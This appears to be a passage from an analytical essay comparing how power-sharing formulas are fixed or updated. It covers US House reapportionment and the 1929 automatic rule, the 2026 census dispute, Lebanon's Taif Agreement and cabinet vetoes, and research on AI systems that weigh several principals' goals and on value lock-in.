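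In April 1926 supporters of reapportionment tried to bring a bill to the floor without the committee's consent, arguing that a constitutional duty took priority over the House's own rules. The House rejected this by 270 votes to 92. In March 1927 another bill for 435 seats, which needed a two-thirds majority, lost by 199 votes to 187.

### How members voted

Napolio and Jenkins analysed eight House votes from 1921 to 1929. They used regression to estimate how much each factor affected a member's vote, holding the others constant. The factors included the member's party, whether the member's state would gain or lose seats on the 1920 figures, which party controlled the state legislature, and the district's population density.

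The prospect of losing seats had by far the most consistent effect. On five of the votes, members from losing states were 64 to 70 percentage points less likely to support reapportionment than members from gaining states. But they were 68 points more likely to support keeping the 460-seat bill alive, because that reapportionment would have spared most of their states from losing seats.

Across all eight votes, Napolio and Jenkins report a smaller effect of 38 points. This is probably too low, because they seem to have coded two votes of May 1928 backwards. They count members who voted to debate a bill as its opponents, and members who voted to send it back to committee as its supporters.

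Party mattered less consistently. Republicans were 51 points more likely than Democrats to support the bill of March 1927, but only 19 points more likely to support the final one in June 1929. After accounting for other influences, the analysis found that members from rural districts voted no differently from other members. A rural motive may still have mattered, because most of the states due to lose seats were rural, so the estimate for lost seats already includes much of its effect. The Census Bureau's *About the 1920 Decennial Census* attributes the deadlock to rural representatives who feared losing power to the cities.

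### The distortion by 1930

The states elected their members according to the 1910 census until the new division first applied in the 1932 election. The table, calculated from the 1930 census, shows four of the states most affected.

| State | Seats before 1932 | Share of seats | Share of population, 1930 | Representation ratio | Seats from 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 11 | 2.5% | 4.6% | 0.54 | 20 |
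| Michigan | 13 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.75 | 17 |
| Missouri | 16 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 1.24 | 13 |
| Vermont | 2 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.56 | 1 |

In 1920, allocating the House in proportion to population would have required moving 12 seats between states, or 2.8% of the total. By 1930 it would have required moving 27, or 6.2%, more than twice as many.

Napolio and Jenkins find that 15% of House votes in the 1920s had margins smaller than the number of seats that should have moved. They don't claim that these votes would have gone the other way, since nobody knows how the states would have drawn the new districts or who would have won them.

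### How the 1929 act reversed the default

The act of 18 June 1929 kept the House at 435 seats and required the executive branch to calculate each state's number of seats after the next census. The result would take effect unless Congress passed a different law. Most earlier bills had also proposed 435 seats, but this automatic reapportionment was new.

Suppose that 160 members want to move seats between states but keep the House at 435, 150 want a larger House, and 125 want no change. Under the old rule, if the first two groups vote against each other's plans, the old shares remain, although 310 members want new ones. Under the 1929 rule, the same disagreement leaves the House at 435 with new shares. Stopping this requires a majority in both chambers and either the president's signature or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. The new default favored the first group by giving it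 what it wanted.

It is harder to explain why members accepted a rule for the 1930 census that they had refused for the 1920 one. They no longer had to defend or attack the disputed wartime count. They also would not face voters in new districts until 1932, and many could not be sure whether their states would gain or lose seats. Eleven states that would have kept all their seats on the 1920 figures lost at least one after 1930, while Louisiana, which would have lost one, lost none.

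Delay and uncertainty did not persuade everyone. Members from states that would have lost seats on the 1920 figures were still 64 percentage points less likely than members from gaining states to vote for the final bill. It passed because enough other members supported it.

Napolio and Jenkins give another reason. Earlier apportionment laws had required districts to be contiguous, compact and roughly equal in population. In January 1929 the bill's sponsor, Edward Fenn of Connecticut, amended it to remove these requirements, so members could hope that friendly state legislatures would draw districts to suit them. The House had voted 200 to 179 to send the bill back to committee in May 1928, but on the day of the amendment it voted 245 to 151 against doing so again. Support for going ahead rose from 62% to 80% among Republicans and from 29% to 41% among Democrats.

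The roll calls only partly support this explanation. In the final vote, Republicans from states with Republican legislatures were 23 points more likely to support the bill than those from states with Democratic ones. But Republicans from states where each party controlled one chamber were 47 points more likely, although they had less reason to expect favourable districts. Among Democrats, having their own party in control of the state legislature made no clear difference.

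### The method of equal proportions

The 1929 act left the formula open to change. By default, the executive would use the previous apportionment's method, Willcox's "major fractions". After the 1930 census, his method and Huntington's "equal proportions" gave the same results. In 1941 Congress made equal proportions the permanent rule, according to the Census Bureau's *Legislation 1902*.

The method first gives every state one seat. It then awards the remaining seats one at a time to the state with the highest priority value:

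Priority value = P / √(n(n + 1))

P is the state's population and n is the number of seats it already has. Suppose three states, Lake, Ridge and Vale, share ten seats. Each starts with one, which leaves seven to award. The table gives the priority values in thousands.

| State | Population | 2nd seat | 3rd seat | 4th seat | 5th seat | 6th seat | Total seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 546,000 | 386.1 | 222.9 | 157.6 | 122.1 | 99.7 | 5 |
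| Ridge | 309,000 | 218.5 | 126.1 | 89.2 | 69.1 | 56.4 | 3 |
| Vale | 145,000 | 102.5 | 59.2 | 41.9 | 32.4 | 26.5 | 2 |

The seven highest values are four of Lake's, two of Ridge's and one of Vale's. Vale wins the last seat with 102.5, just ahead of Lake's next value of 99.7.

The method of major fractions would give that seat to Lake. It divides each population by n + ½ and is the same as the Sainte-Laguë method, apart from the guaranteed first seat. Lake's value for a sixth seat is 546 ÷ 5.5, or 99.3, and Vale's for a second is 145 ÷ 1.5, or 96.7. The states would then have six, three and one seats.

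Each result is fair by a different standard. If Vale gets the seat, Lake has 109,200 people per member and Vale has 72,500, a gap of 51%. If Lake gets it, the figures are 91,000 and 145,000, a gap of 59%. Equal proportions minimises this percentage gap, so it gives the seat to Vale. Major fractions minimises the difference in members per million people. That difference is 4.6 if Vale gets the seat (9.2 for Lake and 13.8 for Vale) and 4.1 if Lake does (11.0 and 6.9), so this method gives the seat to Lake.

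On the 1940 census figures, the major fractions formula gave Michigan 18 seats and Arkansas six, while equal proportions gave them 17 and seven. Arkansas was safely Democratic and Michigan was not, and in 1941 a Democratic Congress chose equal proportions. The automatic rule therefore did not stop the majority from changing the formula once it could see who would gain. Congress has kept equal proportions ever since, even when another formula would have helped the party in power.

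From the 1850s Congress used an older method, which gave each state the whole number in its proportional share and then awarded the leftover seats to the states with the largest fractions. After the 1880 census, officials found that this method would give Alabama eight seats in a House of 299 but only seven in a House of 300. Steingart says that such anomalies mattered little while Congress kept enlarging the House. Once the total was fixed, one state could gain a seat only if another lost one, so the choice of formula mattered more.

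### The size of the House and the shape of districts

The default total is 435, so the House stays that size if members can't agree on a new one. Apart from a temporary increase to 437 when Alaska and Hawaii became states, the House has not grown since 1912. In 1910 it had one member for about every 210,000 people. It now has one for roughly every 762,000, and in *Conspiracy or Complexity and the 4th of July*, Bouk expects that figure to reach a million by mid-century. In *House Arrest*, Bouk (2021) argues that automatic rules like this lock in the assumptions of the people who write them.

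Whether the House should be larger is a separate question. Napolio and Jenkins cite studies in which people in large constituencies have lower opinions of their representatives, but also studies in which large legislatures spend more wastefully. A larger House would match population more closely because each seat would be a smaller share of the total. After the 2020 census, the representation ratio was 1.32 for Wyoming and 0.77 for Delaware, which each have one seat. The House is still much more proportional than the Senate, where Wyoming's ratio is 11.5.

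The 1929 act also left districts within each state unregulated. In 1932 the Supreme Court confirmed that the earlier federal requirements for districts no longer applied. A state could receive its correct number of seats and still draw urban districts with three times as many people as rural ones. Rural voters could keep within a state some of the advantage they had lost between states. In the early 1960s Georgia's Fifth District, which included Atlanta, had 823,680 people, while its Ninth had 272,154. In 1964, in *Wesberry v. Sanders*, the Court ruled that a state's districts must have populations as nearly equal as practicable.

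### Whom the census counts

The Fourteenth Amendment bases House seats on the "whole number of persons in each State". The Census Bureau has taken this to include everyone living in the country, whatever their legal status. In August 2025 President Trump told the Commerce Department, the Bureau's parent department, to start work on a census that excludes people in the country illegally, according to The Independent's *Immigrant rights groups seek to dismiss a Republican lawsuit to exclude noncitizens*. Republican attorneys general in several states sued for similar changes. Missouri also wanted the government to recalculate the seats from the 2020 census, but it dropped its suit in September 2026, according to *Missouri drops lawsuit after Trump administration unveils proposal to cut unauthorized immigrants* (Schneider, 2026).

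By then the Bureau had proposed a rule that went further. It would exclude immigrants without legal status and those in the country legally but without permanent residence, according to Roll Call's *Census overhaul proposed by Trump administration could reshape Congress* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Co-Leads Multistate Fight Against Trump Administration’s Threats* (2026) puts the number at about 16.1 million, including some 3 million in California.

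The Census Bureau defends the rule in *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026). The census has counted people at their "usual residence" since 1790, and the Bureau says this term includes an element of allegiance. It cites *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), in which the Supreme Court allowed the Bureau to count federal employees stationed abroad as residents of their home states. The 24 attorneys general who oppose the rule reply that the Amendment requires a count of all persons.

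The opponents' reading fits the wording better. *Franklin* allowed the Bureau to add people who were temporarily abroad, which does not show that it may leave out people who live in a state all year. But the Court also gave the Bureau considerable discretion and has not yet ruled on whether the Bureau may use it to exclude immigrants.

The proposal would also affect citizens. Education Week's *Changes to Census Could Affect School Funding, Programs* (2026) explains that the Bureau would count people at the home where they spent the most time between 3 January and 1 April. It would use tax records as evidence. Talking Points Memo's *38 Million Low-Income People Could Be Excluded From Census* reports an estimate by the Coalition on Human Needs, an advocacy group, that this test could miss up to 38 million people, many of whom have no tax records or have records with a different address. This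 is an opponent's worst case, but it shows that a technical change in how the Bureau establishes residence could matter more than excluding immigrants.

The effect on House seats is uncertain. Roll Call cites a 2020 Pew Research Center estimate that California, Florida and Texas might each have had one fewer seat if only undocumented immigrants were excluded. It also cites a 2025 study that found a roughly neutral effect on party control of the House since 1980. Neither covered legal temporary immigrants. If the Bureau had left 16.1 million people out of the 2020 count, 3 million of them in California, the state's proportional share would have fallen from about 52 seats to 50.5.

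### Conflict over the inputs

The automatic rule has ended the conflict over whether to update the shares. The House has used new figures after every census since 1930, and Bunk describes the process as "fairly mundane", even though California lost a seat for the first time after 2020. The dispute over immigrants predates the rule, since Vaile made much the same complaint in 1921. But the rule gives opponents of a new division more reason to fight over the count, because they can no longer simply block the division, as they could in the 1920s, and have to change what goes into the formula instead.

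The default also favours whoever controls the count. *The Census Residency Requirements Proposed Regulation is Likely to Be Finalized* (Marcum, 2026) argues that Congress is unlikely to stop the Bureau's rule, because opponents would need enough votes to override a veto, and that a lawsuit or a reversal by the next administration is more promising. That administration will take office in January 2029, nine months after the Bureau must send Congress the exact questions, according to the campaign Hands Off Our Census (2026). Internal drafts described in Talking Points Memo's *The Census Bureau’s Eyebrow-Raising Justification for Sweeping 2030 Changes* suggest that the Bureau intends to go ahead, with a small change to include US nationals who are not citizens.

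A drafter could reduce this danger by letting the calculation run automatically but requiring the legislature's consent to any change in whom the census counts. The old definition would then be as hard to replace as the old seat allocation was in the 1920s, so it would need to be one the parties could accept for a long time. Even a disputed count may distort shares less than no update. Excluding immigrants might take one or two seats from California, whereas the lack of an update had left it nine seats short of what its population justified by 1930.

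## Renegotiating after breakdown: Lebanon's Taif Agreement

Lebanon had no scheduled review or automatic formula for changing its ratio of six Christian seats to five Muslim ones, so its leaders had to renegotiate it during the civil war that began in 1975. Within ten months, the president announced a plan for equal numbers of seats, but leaders took almost fourteen more years to agree on similar terms.

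### The Constitutional Document of 1976

President Suleiman Frangieh, a Maronite, announced the Constitutional Document on 14 February 1976, after Syria mediated between the parties. Christians and Muslims would have equal numbers of seats in parliament. Parliament would choose the prime minister instead of the president, who had previously made the appointment, and most civil service posts would no longer belong to particular sects. The document also put in writing the custom that reserved the three highest offices for a Maronite, a Sunni and a Shia.

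Parity was therefore only one part of the offer, and it would have shifted few seats. Kamal Jumblatt, the Druze leader of an alliance of left-wing and Muslim parties, wanted to end sectarian representation altogether, and the document would have entrenched it in the state's top offices. He also expected to win more by fighting on, because his forces and their Palestinian allies were gaining ground. The army was breaking up, so the government had no force of its own to carry out a settlement. In June, Syria sent troops into Lebanon against Jumblatt's alliance.

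An example with invented numbers shows how both sides might reject a division in one year and accept it later. Suppose that Jumblatt's side thought it had a 65% chance of winning, the Christian parties thought they had a 50% chance, and each expected to lose 5% of what was at stake by fighting on. Jumblatt's side would demand at least 60% and the Christians at least 45%, so no division could satisfy both. If each side instead expected to lose 20%, with the same odds of winning, Jumblatt's side would accept as little as 45% and the Christians 30%, so both would accept an equal split.

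Lebanese leaders met again in Geneva in 1983 and Lausanne in 1984, but did not agree on reform. In December 1985 three militia leaders signed the Tripartite Agreement in Damascus, which also provided for parity. One of them, Elie Hobeika, led the Lebanese Forces, the main Christian militia. Christian opponents of the agreement overthrew him within three weeks, and it collapsed.

### How the deputies reached agreement

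In September 1988 President Amin Gemayel's term ended before parliament had elected a successor. He appointed the army commander, General Michel Aoun, to lead a government, while the existing cabinet carried on in mostly Muslim west Beirut. In March 1989 Aoun declared a war of liberation against the Syrian forces in Lebanon, and months of shelling followed. Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Algeria mediated on behalf of the Arab League and invited Lebanon's parliament to the Saudi city of Taif.

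Voters had elected that parliament in 1972, and it had repeatedly extended its own term because of the war. Of its 99 members, 73 were still alive, and 62 went to Taif. Few commanded fighters, but unlike the militias, they could legally amend the constitution and elect a president. After three weeks of talks, they approved the agreement on 22 October 1989. Khatib and Gardiner (2015), in *Lebanon*, credit the businessman Rafik Hariri, later prime minister, with helping to broker it.

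The deputies had little room to change the passages on Syria, which the Saudi and Syrian governments had largely settled beforehand. Syrian troops would help the state regain control for up to two years and then withdraw to eastern Lebanon. The agreement set no date for them to leave the country, so Aoun rejected it. The deputies elected René Moawad president in November, and a bomb killed him 17 days later. The fighting ended only in October 1990, when Syrian forces drove Aoun from the presidential palace. By then the United States wanted Syria's support against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait that August.

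Exhaustion can explain why many Lebanese politicians accepted parity, but they needed Syria's army to overcome those who refused. Syria then had strong influence over which parts of the agreement took effect.

### The terms

The agreement enlarged parliament from 99 seats to 108 and gave all nine new seats to Muslims, so Muslims and Christians had 54 each. Christians kept all their seats, but their share fell from 54.5% to 50%, much as an IMF member's share can fall while its quota stays the same. A 1992 law raised the total to 128, with 64 for each side.

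The executive changed more than parliament did. The amended constitution moved executive power from the president to the cabinet as a whole, which decides by majority if it can't reach consensus. The president can chair cabinet meetings but has no vote, and must choose the prime minister most deputies prefer. The speaker's term rose from one year to four, which made the leading Shia office much more secure. Unlike the 1976 document, the amended constitution does not specify which sect holds each of the top three offices, although they are still assigned by sect according to custom.

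Parity between Christians and Muslims was supposed to be temporary, and Libnanews' *Taif Agreement* (2026) sets out the three articles of the constitution that govern the transition. Article 24 keeps the division until parliament adopts a non-sectarian election law. Article 95 requires a phased plan and a national body, chaired by the president, to propose the steps. Under Article 22, a Senate with powers limited to fundamental questions will represent the religious communities once voters have elected the first non-sectarian chamber.

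### What each community gained

The table compares seats with the World Religion Database's population estimates, which Khatib and Gardiner reproduce.

| Community | Seats in 1972 (of 99) | Seats since 1992 (of 128) | Share since 1992 | Estimated population | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 54 | 64 | 50.0% | 34% | 1.47 |
| Sunnis | 20 | 27 | 21.1% | 26% | 0.81 |
| Shia | 19 | 27 | 21.1% | 28% | 0.75 |
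| Druze | 6 | 8 | 6.3% | 5% | 1.25 |

The population figures add up to only 93%, and the table omits the two seats for Alawites, a small community that had none before the war. Maronites accounted for most of the Christian loss, with their share of seats falling from 30.3% to 26.6%. They are still over-represented. The Nation cites voter lists from 2016 on which Maronites were 21% of voters, Sunnis 28% and Shia 29%. The Shia ratio is 0.73 based on those lists, and would be about 0.5 based on the 1986 American estimate that Shia were 41% of the population.

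Most of the Shia shortfall comes from the equal division of seats between Christians and Muslims. If all 128 seats were allocated according to the estimates in the table, Shia would have about 38. If only the Muslim half were allocated this way, they would have about 30. The guarantee to Christians therefore accounts for about eight of the missing seats, and the equal split with the Sunnis and the generous Druze share account for about three.

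### The case for parity and the case against it

The 1943 ratio was justified by a census, so its critics could ask for a new one. A new census can't refute parity, because nobody claims that half of Lebanon's citizens are Christian. An equal split is also the most obvious one for two parties to settle on. Supporters of parity often repeat Hariri's remark that the Lebanese had stopped counting. Rabih Haber, a Beirut statistician, told The Nation that proportional shares would give Muslims a permanent majority and that "Lebanon won't be Lebanon anymore".

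The argument for parity between Christians and Muslims depends on treating Lebanon as a partnership of two religions. If the partners are Christians, Sunnis and Shia, equality means a third each. Parity therefore doesn't depend on population numbers, but it still requires a decision about which groups are equal, and that decision favours Christians. It also has no rule for updating the shares until the transition begins. If the Christian share of the population keeps falling, the gap between that share and Christians' guaranteed half will grow, as the gap did under the old ratio. Maktabi, who studied the 1932 census, told The Nation that the system "creates stability in a negative way".

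Politicians still count the members of each religious community. In 1994 the government granted citizenship to 202,520 people, about 79% of them Muslim, according to The Monthly's *Evolution of the Lebanese Electorate 2009-2015* (2025). Christian parties responded with a 2015 law that let descendants of emigrants reclaim Lebanese nationality. Its supporters hoped for hundreds of thousands of mostly Christian applicants, but only about 1,100 people had regained citizenship when the law expired in November 2025. Neither measure could change the number of seats for each religion, but new citizens can vote in mixed districts and strengthen their community's claim in any later renegotiation.

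The distribution of seats between districts also matches the number of voters less closely than it did. According to The Monthly's figures, the number of voters rose by 44% between 2009 and 2025 in Akkar, a mostly Sunni district in the north, and by 9% in Keserwan, a Maronite one near Beirut. Akkar has seven seats and Keserwan has five. Akkar had 1.8 times as many voters per seat as Keserwan in 2009, and 2.4 times as many in 2025.

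### Why the transition never began

The agreement gave the militias six months to disarm and Syria two years to pull back to eastern Lebanon, but it set no deadline for creating a non-sectarian chamber. A deadline might not have been enough. Most militias disarmed by 1991 because Syria and the new government forced them to, but Hezbollah, the Shia movement that Iran supports, kept its weapons to fight the Israeli occupation of the south. Syria ignored its deadline, and nobody could enforce it.

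Khatib and Gardiner write that Syria in effect controlled Lebanese politics after the war. When the president, prime minister and speaker quarrelled, they took the dispute to Damascus. This kept the settlement working but gave Lebanese leaders little practice in resolving disputes themselves. Syria also had little reason to promote a reform that might have made them more united. Huge protests after Hariri's assassination in February 2005 helped force Syrian troops out that April.

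Lebanese leaders had their own reasons to wait. Christians would give up their guaranteed half of parliament for a Senate with limited powers, which would be created only after the election in which they lost the guarantee. Muslim leaders also benefit from sectarian posts. Khatib and Gardiner explain that politicians win loyalty by providing the jobs and services that a weak state doesn't, so they would lose supporters if the state became stronger. The national body that Article 95 requires has never met.

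Taif was meant to end reserved shares in the civil service except in the highest grade, where Christians and Muslims would hold equal numbers of posts. Prime Minister Nawaf Salam complained in October 2026 that officials had instead extended the shares to the lowest ranks, according to the Lebanese broadcaster Al Jadeed (2026).

### Doha and the blocking third

After Syria's army left, the parties turned to a threshold that Taif had created. Major decisions, such as the budget, treaties and election laws, need the approval of two thirds of the cabinet's ministers, and the cabinet falls if more than a third resign. A party or alliance that holds more than a third of the posts, which Lebanese politicians call the blocking third, can therefore block these decisions or bring down the government.

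In November 2006 all five Shia ministers and a Christian ally resigned from a cabinet of 24. The opposition argued that a cabinet without Shia was unconstitutional, but it took nine resignations to bring the cabinet down, so it stayed in office. In May 2008 the cabinet moved against Hezbollah's private communications network, and fighters led by Hezbollah seized much of Beirut. The parties then negotiated in Doha, Qatar, and agreed on a new president, an election law and a cabinet of 30, with 16 ministers for the majority, 11 for the opposition and three for the president. The eleventh minister gave the opposition a veto, because ten would have been exactly a third of the cabinet and a veto required more than a third.

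Doha did not amend the constitution, but Hezbollah and its allies demanded similar terms afterwards. In January 2011, 11 of 30 ministers resigned and the government fell. The number of resignations explains the collapse better than the loss of Shia representation, which Khatib and Gardiner give as the cause. The same loss had not brought down the cabinet in 2006, and some of the 11 were Christians.

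Parliament's seat quotas have stayed the same since 1992, while shares of the cabinet have shifted with the balance of power. Hezbollah gained its veto after showing it could take Beirut. In February 2025, after a war with Israel had weakened Hezbollah, Salam formed a 24-member cabinet in which it and its Shia ally Amal had no blocking third. They kept the finance ministry, whose minister must sign any decree that spends money. Negotiating each cabinet anew makes the shares more flexible, but it rewards whoever can threaten force and can leave the country without a full government for months.

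### The postponed election and the expatriate vote

Lebanon was due to elect a new parliament in May 2026. The main dispute before the vote was about emigrants, as it had been in 1943. In 2018 and 2022, registered voters abroad voted for deputies in their home districts, but the existing law provides for a separate "16th district" in which they elect six deputies. Abou Zeid and Succar (2026), in *Expatriate voting row adds to doubts over Lebanon's parliamentary elections*, describe the choice as one between voting for six seats and voting for all 128.

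The parties expected the two options to produce different parliaments. Opponents of Hezbollah had done well among voters abroad in 2022, and could gain seats in many districts if votes from abroad counted in all of them. A separate district for these voters would limit their effect to six seats. Hezbollah and Amal, whose leader Nabih Berri is the speaker, argued that their candidates could not campaign freely in countries that treat Hezbollah as a terrorist organisation.

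In February the justice ministry's legal advisers supported a vote for all 128 seats, but their opinion was not binding and the cabinet avoided a decision (Wehbe and Jaroudi, 2026, *Lebanon's election uncertainty grows*). Salam later endorsed their opinion. Berri's aide Ali Hassan Khalil replied that only parliament could suspend part of a law (Wehbe and Jaroudi, 2026, *Parliamentary elections clock ticks*). Khalil was right about the law, but Berri controlled parliament's agenda and had not put the government's amendment to a vote.

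War between Israel and Hezbollah then overtook the dispute. In March, 76 of the 128 deputies voted to extend their term by two years, according to Azatutyun's *Լիբանանը 2 տարով հետաձգում է խորհրդարանական ընտրությունները*. By October politicians were discussing a further extension to 2030, although Libnanews' *Prolonger le Parlement jusqu’en 2030 ?* (2026) found no decision or agreement on it.

### Implementing Taif or replacing it

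On 7 October 2026, at a ceremony for the constitution's centenary, Salam called for Taif to be implemented in full and then corrected where experience had exposed gaps. He asked whether the Lebanese had applied only the parts that redistributed power. Two days earlier, a parliamentary subcommittee had begun work on ten election proposals, according to Libnanews' *Législatives* (2026). In Naharnet's *Bou Saab after electoral law session* (2026), the deputy speaker said that some of them follow Taif and would create a Senate.

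The parties disagree about which part of Taif to carry out first. The Lebanese Forces, now a political party, told the subcommittee that they would not discuss a new election law until the state had dealt with Hezbollah's weapons. They wanted an early election under the existing law. In late November the Shia mufti Ahmad Kabalan demanded a non-sectarian chamber, while another senior Shia cleric, Ali al-Khatib, linked the weapons to an Israeli withdrawal and the protection of people in the south. Salam argues in Naharnet's *Salam says decisions of war and peace can't be taken outside state* (2026) that Taif never separated political reform from the dissolution of militias.

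Each side has reason to fear going first. If Hezbollah disarmed, Christian parties could keep their half of parliament and again postpone creating the Senate. If Christians gave up parity while Hezbollah was still armed, they would face a Muslim majority and a militia they could not resist. Exchanging smaller steps on set dates would reduce the risk to both sides, but someone would still have to enforce the dates.

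Other proposals would replace the formula. Under the "Orthodox" proposal of 2013, each sect would have elected only its own deputies. This would have stopped Muslim voters from choosing Christian deputies, but candidates would no longer have needed to appeal to other sects. Parliamentary committees approved the proposal, but the full chamber never voted on it. Some Christian politicians prefer a federation. Hezbollah's opponents have accused it of wanting to divide seats equally among Christians, Sunnis and Shia, which it denies. By the World Religion Database's estimates, this would give Christians 0.98 times their share of the population and Shia 1.19 times theirs. This division would also be fixed, and it would leave no seats for the Druze unless one of the three groups gave some up.

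By early December 2026 the cabinet had approved changes to the election law, and Lebanon24 (2026) reported that guaranteed representation for women now depended on parliament.

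## Applying the record to AI goals set for several parties at one moment

Lebanon's settlements fixed how many deputies each community would have but left the deputies free to change their minds. People who build an AI system to act for several parties could fix both how much each party counts and what each party wants. The evidence on such systems consists of mathematical models, small experiments and developers' descriptions of how their systems should behave. It includes no long-running case comparable to Lebanon or the IMF.

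### A weighted sum of goals

Suppose that two people, companies or states own one AI system. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, call such owners principals. Each has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the principal likes more. The system could then choose the action with the highest expected value of

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

Here U₁ and U₂ are the principals' utilities, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. If the designers fix the weights at the start, the system makes the same trade-off between the principals in every later decision, however much their numbers, wealth or strength change.

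The usual justification is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one principal better off without making another worse off. Harsanyi showed that if the principals agree on what each policy would probably lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. His theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the principals still have to bargain over them.

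A party's weight in an AI's goals can be as misleading a guide to its influence as a vote share. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. At equal weights of 0.5, the robot cuts the cake in half, because that scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15. It would still cut the cake in half if Alice's weight rose to 0.66, but at 0.67 it would give her the whole cake.

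The weights are also meaningless until the parties agree on a scale for their utilities, because inflating a party's numbers has the same effect as giving it a larger weight. If Alice had reported 90, 60 and 0, equal weights would have given her the whole cake.

### Why the weights move when beliefs differ

Harsanyi's result fails when the principals disagree about the facts. Suppose Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but both would prefer a robot that gives the whole cake to whoever was right, because each expects 27 from it (90% of 30) and 20 from an equal split. Critch and Russell prove that no robot with fixed weights can offer both 27.

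Under the general theorem, a Pareto-optimal system must multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that this principal's original beliefs assigned to everything the system has since observed. It must also use each principal's own beliefs to estimate how well an action would serve that principal.

For example, two parties start with equal weights. Party A thinks an event is 80% likely, and party B thinks it is 20% likely.

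| What happens | A's weight × probability | B's weight × probability | New weights, A:B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event occurs | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 80:20 |
| The event does not occur | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 20:80 |

Each party expects to gain from this rule, so both have reason to sign. A thinks it has an 80% chance of ending up with 80% of the weight and a 20% chance of ending up with 20%, so it expects 68%. B also expects 68%, though they can't both be right. If a second event with the same forecasts also occurs, the weights become 94:6. If the parties had agreed about the probabilities, the weights would have stayed equal, as Harsanyi's theorem requires.

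Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small system that works this way and moves across a grid representing a frozen lake. One principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other prefers goal 2 and believes that one move in five slips. In a run where every move succeeded, the system first headed for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. If the principals had started with equal weights, those eight moves would have raised the first one's weight to 86%. In a second run, on slippery ice, the first move slipped. The first principal had thought this impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero.

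### Weight that follows prediction instead of power

The rule gives more weight to the party that predicts better, regardless of its power or population. If A's population triples or B's army collapses, the weights change only if the parties had given different probabilities to what the system observed. The weights can even move against the balance of power. Suppose the event in the table is that B's economy overtakes A's. Because A correctly expected this, its weight rises to 80% just as it becomes the weaker party. Critch and Russell don't discuss this case, but it follows from their formula. In the bargaining model discussed earlier, 80% is far more than B would let A have, unless fighting were ruinous.

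The formula also cannot admit a new party. A party that starts with a weight of zero stays at zero, because zero times any probability is zero. Bosnia's Others are in a similar position, since they can gain seats in the Presidency only if parliament changes the constitution.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The parties must know which policy the system will follow and what one another believes, and must still disagree after listening to one another's views. The system must remember everything it has observed, and each party's utility function must stay the same. Critch and Russell also leave out any control the parties have over the system after they create it, and say future work should model this in detail.

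That omission matters most for comparison with voting institutions. A party that loses its bet has a reason to withdraw, and Critch and Russell expect better negotiations only if the parties remain "willing to uphold the contract" afterwards. Desai and colleagues examined how the losing side would judge its prospects in the frozen-lake experiment. The principal who wanted goal 2 expected a good result until the system turned away, when its estimate dropped sharply. They acknowledge that such a party may want to end the cooperation. Fearon described the same commitment problem between states. Desai and colleagues don't model what happens if the loser leaves.

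### Whether values could stay fixed for good

Some writers worry less about the weights than about how long any set of goals might last. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warned that whoever shapes the first very capable AI systems might fix their own values for an extremely long time. He recommended keeping options open while people reflect. Holden Karnofsky also took the idea seriously, but in the earlier Cold Takes piece *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he called his own discussion of it hand-wavy and noted that no detailed technical report supported it.

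*AGI and Lock-In* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how an institution could use AI to preserve its values. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Computers could store complex values in many places and correct copying errors. AI systems could carry out those values, and the institution could guard against drift by restarting an unchanged copy of the original system to judge difficult cases. If most of the world's economic and military powers backed such an institution, it could last for millions of years.

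Finnveden and his co-authors claim that this would be feasible, not that it is likely. They are most confident about storing the information and protecting a dominant institution from attack, and less confident that AI systems can be given the intended values and keep them. If AI systems hold values as people do, as a mixture of habits and intuitions, new experience could change those values. The scenario also requires enough powerful states to agree, and the Security Council's record gives little reason to expect that they would.

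*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of lock-in that can happen without anyone planning it. A chatbot learns opinions from its users and repeats them back, and the users take this as independent confirmation. The next version learns from these more confident users, so the same opinion counts repeatedly.

Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model multiplies the number of users by how much the AI trusts each user and how much each user trusts the AI. If the product is above 1, the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 in both directions are enough. Qiu and colleagues caution that people may give less weight to a source as the group behind it grows, and that fact-checking and other independent information counteract the effect.

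They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model took advice from an authority that summarised their own views. After 200 rounds on one topic, opinions that had started in two camps were tightly clustered. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but is weaker evidence about people, since one model played every participant and the experimenters told the participants how far to trust the authority. WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with GPT models, is more relevant. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions came out and stayed lower, though in other cases it rose. A new version may also attract different users or different tasks, so the drops fit the hypothesis but don't prove it.

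These findings complicate any plan to keep an AI system's goals up to date by asking people what they want. If the system has influenced their answers, an update may only confirm its existing goals. Qiu and colleagues say that developers wrongly treat users' preferences as independent of the model. They think personalised systems would not remove the problem, because each user would have a smaller echo chamber. The danger resembles the one in the US House, where whoever controls the census can influence the automatic allocation of seats, though this comparison is an inference.

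### Who can revise developers' documents

Today's leading developers have not fixed their systems' goals permanently. Anthropic published a new statement of its Claude models' intended values and behaviour on 21 January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) calls itself the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, but also says that it will probably change in important ways. Elsewhere Anthropic says that it doesn't intend the text as a rigid legal document.

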